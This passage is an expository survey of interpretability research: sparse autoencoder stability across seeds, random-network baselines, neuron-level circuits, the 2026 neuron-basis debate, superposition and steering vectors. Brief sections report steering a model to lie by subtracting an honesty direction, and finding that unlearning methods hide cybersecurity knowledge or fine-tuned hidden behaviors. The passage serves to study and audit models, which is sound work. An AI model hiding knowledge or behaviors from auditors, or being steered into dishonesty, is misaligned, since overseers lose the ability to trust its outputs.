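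Features interfere with each other more in the artificial space than in Gemma-2-2B. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the other active features typically shift the reading of any one feature by about 0.45, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma-2-2B, so recovery rates may be higher in real models. But the theory was true of the artificial activations by construction, and most of the autoencoders still failed, so an autoencoder's failure on a real model is not enough to refute the theory.

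### Different seeds, different features

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a model has one true list of features and autoencoders find it, the seed should not affect which features they learn. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and matched latents across autoencoders, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if both matches gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30 percent were shared. On Pythia 160M, with 32,000 latents, 42 percent were shared, and even with nine seeds about 35 percent of latents appeared in only one autoencoder.

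Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only one autoencoder would miss many interpretable features without knowing it.

The amount of overlap depends heavily on the training method. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger lists of latents. Autoencoders with the older penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Earlier studies with smaller lists had found more than 90 percent of latents shared between seeds on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. They conclude that the latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a universal list of the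 features a model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues examined what the unstable latents are in a larger experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. They counted a latent as reappearing in another autoencoder if any decoder vector there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own, a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs, but most reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none.

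Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset the unstable latents being active less often. Stable latents also corresponded more often to phrases and broader meanings. The word "substring" appeared in 11 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 39 percent for unstable latents.

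Each run's unstable latents together span roughly the same lower-dimensional part of activation space, although the individual directions differ between runs. This would happen if a feature had several dimensions, like the weekday circle, since many sets of directions can cover a circle equally well. If so, the pattern would count against the version of the theory in which every feature has one direction. But Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same pattern artificially, using true features that had one direction each and were confined to a low-dimensional region. The autoencoders recovered the region but not the directions. The evidence so far doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

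Comparisons across seeds also need a baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity of decoder vectors across seeds with the similarity expected between random lists of vectors. With limited computing power, training could appear to have converged, judging by reconstruction error, while the similarity was still within 1.5 percent of the random level.

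### Random networks and random directions

Researchers often judge latents by whether a language model can describe them. They give one model passages where the latent is active and have it write an explanation, which another model uses to predict where the latent will be active. Accurate predictions suggest that the latent represents something. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to transformers that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the activations.

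In many settings, the scores for the random versions were close to those for the trained models. The results overlapped for the largest model, while smaller models showed a clearer difference. In a control condition, each occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, so the activations no longer identified the words, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

Latents from random networks mostly responded to one token or a handful of tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to more varied tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. A forum reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* notes that all three sampled latents from the random networks respond to single tokens, and attributes part of the result to the procedure for generating explanations.

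Single-token latents in a random network plausibly reflect real sparse features in superposition, because the network gives each token its own vector and a vocabulary has far more tokens than the network has dimensions. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself may have this structure and that random layers largely preserve it. An autoencoder that finds this structure describes the activations correctly but reveals nothing the model learned. High explanation scores therefore can't support the claim that a latent is part of the model's learned computation.

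Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed all the decoder's directions at random, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights at random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder's directions change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The goal in the causal editing test below is to change a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The explained variance is for JumpReLU autoencoders, and the editing scores are for BatchTopK ones.

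| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing score | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored nearly as high on interpretability (0.88 against 0.90). When the researchers used the single best latent to classify texts by properties such as topic and sentiment, fully random directions did as well as trained ones in at least one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

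The soft-frozen version can still learn a good deal, so its result is less damaging than it seems. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine with the feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the restriction. That is a strong alignment in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random vectors are nearly perpendicular. The versions with truly random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so those tests detect something that training adds. The classification test with one latent provides the weakest evidence of learned features of the four. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the approach.

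### Probing against simple baselines

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, they should make probes easier to train, particularly when examples are few or unreliable. A probe given a latent for "mentions of living rooms" has less to learn than one given thousands of uninterpreted coordinates. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on 113 classification tasks, mostly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. They compared probes trained on selected latents with standard methods, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, trained on the raw activations.

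They asked whether a researcher who already had the standard methods would gain from adding the autoencoder. For each task, the researcher would pick the method that did best on validation data, then evaluate it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder was the pick for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it slightly lowered average performance. The team then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and made one class much rarer than the other. They also flipped some of the labels and tested probes on altered data, for example in another language. The latents gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions, and they often did worse on the altered data. Results on AxBench, a steering benchmark covered in a later section, were similarly unfavorable.

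This is good evidence against one practical use of current autoencoders, but weaker evidence against the theory. The latents cannot contain more information than the activation, and an imperfect autoencoder loses some. The winning baseline was often logistic regression, a linear probe that should also have done badly if most concepts had no direction.

### The defenders' reply

*Position* (2025) defends autoencoders by arguing that the negative results concern known concepts, while most of the successes involve unknown ones. In probing and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect or change it. In other tasks, nobody knows the concept beforehand. An auditor might want to find which properties of a text bias a model's output, or a medical researcher which features of a record predict an outcome. Autoencoders would then be useful for generating hypotheses that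 researchers can check by other means. This role does not require a complete or unique list of features, and accepting it means giving up the original hope of surveying every feature.

In October 2026 Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, the researchers behind the capacity bounds, defended the stronger claim that a true list exists. Their paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a list of M, and that the activation determines which features are active and how strongly. The second condition excludes cases like A and C in the pentagon. The paper also assumes that every set of K features occurs together in a wide enough variety of strengths. It then proves that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features per input, and that a list with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least twice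 as many features at once.

They give the example of someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and could save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second invented word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" save more space over many situations.

Another theorem concerns lists that are too short. If the sparsity is right, an autoencoder with too few latents should recover the most frequent features of its training data, and a larger one should recover those plus some rarer ones. Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two models that convert whole texts into vectors:

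- Many latents of a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one. About 70 percent of those in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents did.
- Autoencoders trained on different data should share many latents. Across pairs drawn from five datasets, 26 to 59 percent matched. For directions from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was mostly 0 and at most 15 percent.
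- Large autoencoders should recover both general and specific features. In hierarchies of geography, species and word prefixes, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes.

The third prediction is the most informative. Earlier work had found that general latents "split" into specific ones as the list grows, which suggested there is no natural level of detail. The theory implies that the general latents should return if the list keeps growing, and in some cases they did.

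### The tool or the theory

An incomplete search for a real list of features would produce several of these failures. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the autoencoders recovered mainly the most frequent features, and the unstable latents of Gerasimov and colleagues were active less than half as often as the stable ones. The failures reported so far are therefore mainly evidence against the tool, and against any claim that a particular autoencoder has found all of a model's features.

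The danger is that defenders can blame the tool for every failure, just as researchers can always look for new labels after a failed probe. The uniqueness theorem suggests a test that would rule this out. If two very different lists described a model's activations exactly and equally concisely, at least one assumption of the theory would be false for that model. Current autoencoders are too inaccurate for this test, because when 15 percent of the variance is missing, two different lists may both be poor approximations of the same true list.

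The theorem's assumptions are also stronger than anything observed in a language model. Real text does not contain every combination of features, since some exclude one another. The predictions about shared latents use the word "many" without giving a number, so it is unclear how low the figures of 70 percent or 26 to 59 percent would have had to be to count against the theory.

Latents might also persist because of the text itself. Heap and colleagues found that random networks yield latents for individual tokens, and a latent for a common token would presumably reappear in larger autoencoders and across datasets. Running the same three tests on a model with randomized weights would show how much of the persistence comes from what the model has learned.

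## Single neurons, from polysemanticity to the dispute of 2026

Sparse autoencoders became popular partly because researchers had given up on interpreting networks one neuron at a time. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up too early. If these groups are right, part of the theory of superposition is also in doubt, because that theory was the standard explanation for why neurons seemed uninterpretable.

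### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Single neurons looked promising at first. In 2017 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews, and found one unit that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they set this unit by hand, the network wrote reviews with the matching sentiment. In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described how the image network InceptionV1 recognizes a dog's head by combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But the same network had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That neuron became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron.

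Other evidence counted against interpreting neurons individually. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons in image networks looked as meaningful as single neurons. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one clear pattern in one dataset and a different pattern in another, so an explanation based on one dataset may be an illusion.

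In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the interpretation of neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a GPT-2 neuron's activations and wrote an explanation, then used only that explanation to guess the neuron's activations on other text. The guesses rarely matched well. Cammarata, who had started the project, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point rubric. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

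Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one possible explanation of it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents one feature along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (0.8, −0.6). The directions are at right angles, and there are no more features than dimensions, so this is not superposition. Yet both neurons respond to both features. In a case like this, rotating the axes is enough to recover the features, without using more directions than neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports something similar for AlexNet, an early image network, where the directions of greatest variation in the activations explained the network better than its neurons did and were easier for people to understand.

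### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with autoencoder latents as building blocks for circuits. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a particular behavior. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is". They measured this preference by m, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they let its units work normally and fixed all other units at their average activations:

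faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m for the whole model − m with no units)

For example, if m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every unit fixed and 4.8 with only the circuit working, the faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, fixing the units in the circuit and letting the rest work normally. If the model still gives the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one, the circuit has left out units that can do the same job.

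Earlier comparisons made neurons look inefficient, but they used the output of the feed-forward block, after the neurons' vectors have been summed. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the activations form a privileged basis and the summed output does not. The result matches the theory, which predicts simpler circuits from the activations than from the summed output.

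A better way of choosing units closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoders. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's contribution by changing its activation in small steps, which gives noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead froze the non-linear parts of the network at their values for the given input. The frozen network is linear, so one backward pass gives every unit's contribution. They used the frozen network only to choose the units and ran the final tests on the original model. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of autoencoder latents. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, because the feed-forward block's output is exactly the sum of their contributions.

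In a second experiment, the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method picked out 257 neurons for this question, and the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Anthropic researchers had used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find the same groups in a different model. The resemblance is partly due to how the researchers selected the neurons, so the interventions are better evidence. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state, and changing any group except "state" changed the top answer. For most of the dataset's 50 questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

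A small circuit does not show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. A neuron that helps with plural subjects might do something unrelated in a text about chemistry, and a grammar test would never reveal it. A smaller circuit is mostly just more convenient to study, but Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

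### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata's essay makes the stronger claim that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in models being readable.

On the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels push it in the opposite direction. The new label resembles the change from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" in Othello, and it raises the same suspicion that researchers can always find a new label afterward. But "V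 shape" also predicts how the neuron responds to images without cats or cars, so researchers can test the label on images that weren't used to choose it.

*Zoom In* had also described a car feature that seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads this combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and later layers use the signal to recognize both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

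Two of his experiments bear on the theory. Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the amount of superposition depends on the number of features relative to the available dimensions, and on how sparse and important the features are. These factors should change little if the model size and training data stay the same. If the judgments of interpretability are sound, superposition was not the main reason the original neurons looked incoherent.

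In the other experiment, reported by Leiphone, Cammarata reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. The 10 neurons covered broader categories. One, for example, responded to curves at all the angles that had previously had separate detectors. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, these 10 should have become uninterpretable mixtures, so the result is evidence against superposition in that layer. But the layer detects curves, which are common in images, and in the toy model common features don't share dimensions because they would interfere too often. A better test would shrink a layer that detects many rare and unrelated things.

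Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out during training from one feature to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

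This explanation risks being too flexible, because almost any two things can be connected with enough steps. In an example from Leiphone, a neuron for rapeseed flowers expands to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. Unlike superposition, this explanation implies that the intermediate steps should appear in that order in copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way, and that it holds everywhere he has looked. A useful comparison would be to present the meanings of two randomly chosen neurons as belonging to one neuron and see how often a judge finds a connection.

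### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" rather than neurons. Most recent models use gated neurons, which read the stream h′ with two sets of weights, g and u:

a = SiLU(g · h′) × (u · h′)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero. If the gate score g · h′ is 4 and u · h′ is −2, then a is about −7.9. If the gate score is −4 instead, a is only about 0.1. A gated neuron can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, adding its output vector to the stream when positive and subtracting it when negative. These two signs are the neuron's poles, and they can have different meanings.

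In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He says these figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be described as a single job with a blurred edge or as three jobs.

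The difference between 1.7 percent in 2023 and 90 percent in 2026 is therefore hard to interpret, because the model, the tools and the criterion all changed. Running the new tools on GPT-2 would help separate the effects of these changes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, estimated that less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings is understood. His estimate is compatible with legible neurons, because someone can know what each part responds to without knowing how the parts produce a behavior.

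### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire makes its more technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent.

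This sparsity makes neurons easier to study, because a researcher can concentrate on strong activations. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because a polysemantic neuron can also be inactive on most tokens. Suppose a neuron responds to eight unrelated features, each present on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others. The neuron will be active on 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7 percent of tokens, almost the same as the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept.

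Their analysis of what neurons do bears more directly on this question. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" with similar causes and effects. Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some were truly polysemantic. The analysis also includes baselines that replace neurons with random directions. Showing that neurons are special requires these baselines, because a clustering method might find only a few modes in any direction.

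They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Replacing its strong activations with ones guessed from the description repaired 73 percent of the damage that the test could repair at best.
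- **Writing new text:** from the description, it was possible to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy, because random text will seldom resemble the passages that activate a specialized neuron. It would be harder to separate those passages from similar ones that don't activate it. Simulation is more demanding, because the guessed activations have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. But Heap and colleagues got good descriptions even from random networks, so these tests also need a randomized model for comparison.

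A reply from November 2026 looked at more models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9 percent rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rises about twentyfold. The same happens in every family of ordinary, "dense" models in the study, which do not divide their layers into experts:

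| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues used also depends on which neurons one counts. Each layer has a shared expert that is always on, which they left untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12 percent, which is still above the original 7.8 percent.

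These counts concern how convenient a model is to read. Reading everything a large model does on one token means going through hundreds of thousands of activations, whether or not each neuron has a clear meaning. Another of inneratom-ai's results is more relevant to what neurons mean. Expert neurons look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens rather than from the neurons. The check has not yet covered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

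The choice of text may matter as much as the model, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Researchers study a model's internals partly to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works only on ordinary text would not help with that.

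### Reading a neuron by what it writes

Most of this work describes a neuron by what activates it. But a neuron also adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine that vector's effect in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work for Anthropic's fellowship program. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a neuron that is active both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John". An automated description of its inputs did not mention the name.

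To read output vectors, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* earlier in 2026. The lens translates a vector in the middle of the network into a ranked list of words, as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and consider the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. Calculate how a tiny change there would affect the final activation at token t and at each later token t′. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, contains the answer.
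2. Repeat this for many tokens in 1,000 prompts and average the matrices. The result is a single matrix for each layer, Jℓ.
3. Multiply the vector of interest by Jℓ. This stands in for all the remaining layers.
4. Apply the model's usual final steps, which are normalization, multiplication by the output vectors of the vocabulary, and softmax. Then rank the words by their scores.

In symbols, with W_U for the matrix of output vectors:

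Jℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hℓ,t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jℓ h))

Averaging separates a vector's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose adding (1, 0) to the stream raises the score of "John" by 1 on every prompt, while adding (0, 1) raises it by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average effect of (0, 1) is zero, so the lens links only (1, 0) to "John". The lens averages over the differences between texts that kept the "king" and "queen" theorems from applying to the middle layers, but the average may describe a particular text poorly.

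It also has practical limits. It covers only single-token concepts unless one extends it, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to tokens with erratic derivatives. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and combines the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups.

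Shone and Dunlap use the lens, together with interventions, to answer three standard objections to neurons. In response to the objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts, they report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on the theory because a neuron always writes along the same line, so if unrelated features shared it, its output vector should promote unrelated words. But the lens shows only words, so it could miss anything else the vector carried that has no single-word name, such as a position in a sentence.

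The next objection is that the same concept may be represented differently in different layers, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when the researchers moved them to other layers. This result is slightly at odds with the purpose of the J-lens, which was invented to correct for changes in representation between layers. The two are compatible if the changes are small in most layers and large near the beginning, where the older method without the correction gives unreadable results.

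The last objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. The facts are distributed in the sense of Hinton and colleagues, except that each unit in the pattern has a meaning people can recognize.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

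In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector whenever its input conditions are met. They tested whether neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs could replace trained tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did.

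Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined models after "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

These results measure how convenient neurons are to use. Neurons need no extra training or labels, so it is useful that they match a trained steering method. But good detection doesn't establish that a neuron has only one meaning, because a polysemantic neuron could also detect well if its other meanings seldom came up in the texts it had to classify. The weaker detection is also only weak evidence for superposition, since a classifier trained for a task has an advantage over any single ready-made unit, even one with a single meaning.

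### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) keeps part of the theory. Linsefors believes that a well-trained transformer working near its full capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons.

One of her reasons is that the stream has a much greater need for compression. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total. All of them write to a stream with 4,096 entries, where at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular. So the neurons' outputs have to overlap in the stream even if every neuron has a single, clear meaning.

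She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A neuron that detects one thing in a noisy stream can cut off small disturbances, as in the pentagon. If each neuron also stood for several things, later layers would receive ambiguous signals on top of the noise. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did compute in superposition, but Linsefors claims that doing so isn't worthwhile in a full-size model.

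This position would explain why neurons can appear monosemantic while describing the residual stream still takes a long list of directions. It also limits what we can infer about language models from InceptionV1, which has no residual stream. Even if Cammarata is right about InceptionV1's neurons, a transformer's residual stream may contain a lot of superposition.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic still described neurons as polysemantic, writing in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features in a way that depends on context. But they agree with Linsefors about the stream, and they point out that this makes it harder to read a network from its weights. Even with a perfect list of features, features that never occur together can have strong connections because they share the stream's limited space. These connections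 only appear to have a function, so the weights between neurons could be misleading even if each neuron represented a single feature.

A fact does not need its own neuron, so Linsefors's view can allow for language models that seem to know more facts than they have neurons. There are about 490 billion ways to choose three neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and the facts that Shone and Dunlap traced involve combinations of related neurons. A defender of superposition could reply that the theory already describes storing many facts as overlapping combinations. The two sides would then disagree about whether the neurons in a combination are related in meaning to the fact, as "Texas" is to "Austin", or are there only because they were available.

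Linsefors also cites a count from VPD, Goodfire's method for breaking a model's weights into components. VPD finds fewer active components in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons, whereas superposition in the neurons would suggest more. But the count would also be low if VPD missed rare components, as sparse autoencoders miss rare features.

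## Steering vectors and representation engineering

A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever the input activates it. Researchers can also add a vector, called a steering vector, while a model generates text, to make the text more cheerful, formal or honest. They can compute a steering vector from a few dozen examples, without knowing what any single neuron does.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

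The usual recipe is called contrastive activation addition. To make a steering vector for sentiment, a researcher does the following:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in sentiment, such as requests for a glowing review and a scathing review of the same film.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the activations for the positive prompts, average those for the negative prompts, and subtract.
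4. Add the difference, multiplied by a strength α, to the stream at that layer while the model writes new text.

In symbols,

v = (average h on positive prompts) − (average h on negative prompts)

h′ = h + αv

Suppose the stream has two entries. The positive prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and the negative ones give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so v = (3, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (2, 2) becomes (3.5, 1.5).

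The method does not specify which layer to use or how strongly to apply the vector. Researchers often start from a middle layer, try several strengths and keep whichever works best on held-out examples. The text changes little when the strength is low and degrades when it is high. Researchers have made such vectors for many traits, including a model's tendency to refuse requests.

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to expect the subtraction to work. If every activation is a sum of feature directions W₁, W₂ and so on, then

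v = Δ₁W₁ + Δ₂W₂ + Δ₃W₃ + …

where each Δ is the difference in that feature's average strength between the two sets of prompts. If the prompts differ only in sentiment, every other Δ is zero and v points along the sentiment direction. If requests for glowing reviews also happen to be longer, v includes some of the direction for length. The −1 in the example could come from a difference of this kind. So even if the hypothesis is true, the vector is only as clean as the prompts.

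### A justification from neuroscience

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave this area of research its name and a rationale. They contrast the Sherringtonian view in cognitive neuroscience, which explains cognition by the connections between individual neurons in circuits, with the Hopfieldian view, which explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. They argue that the circuit view has struggled to explain anything beyond simple mechanisms, and recommend working "top-down", starting from a model's representations of concepts such as honesty and ignoring the lower-level machinery. They also point out that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

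A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), also centers its analysis on the activity of a population of neurons. It divides the work into reading a representation and then using it to control the model.

The method depends very little on this view. The residual stream is a running total, so the difference between two of its averages is a sum to which each neuron contributes its output vector multiplied by the change in its average activation. A researcher can therefore describe the same steering vector one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap's finding that steering with selected neurons works about as well as trained methods also suggests that the choice of unit matters less than the top-down argument implies.

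Steering needs a direction that has roughly the same effect in many different texts. The Hopfieldian view does not imply that such a direction exists, because a population of neurons can hold information in a circle or an onion code instead. It also does not predict which concepts researchers can steer, at which layer or how strongly. The view gives a reason to study populations of neurons, but the assumption about directions comes from the linear representation hypothesis.

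### Steering toward honesty

Zou and colleagues used a variant of this method to find a direction for honesty. They gave a chat model true statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and recorded the activations under both. They then took the difference within each pair of activations and used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. They report that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough. The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions on new examples with over 90 percent accuracy.

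Adding the vector also changed what the model wrote. When told to lie, the model placed the world's highest mountain in the United States, but with the vector added, it named Mount Everest. Subtracting the vector made a model lie when it would otherwise have told the truth.

A larger test used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the percentages of correct answers from two sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat:

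| Model | No steering | One fixed vector | A new vector for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 34.1 | 47.9 |
| 13 billion parameters | 35.9 | 42.4 | 54.0 |

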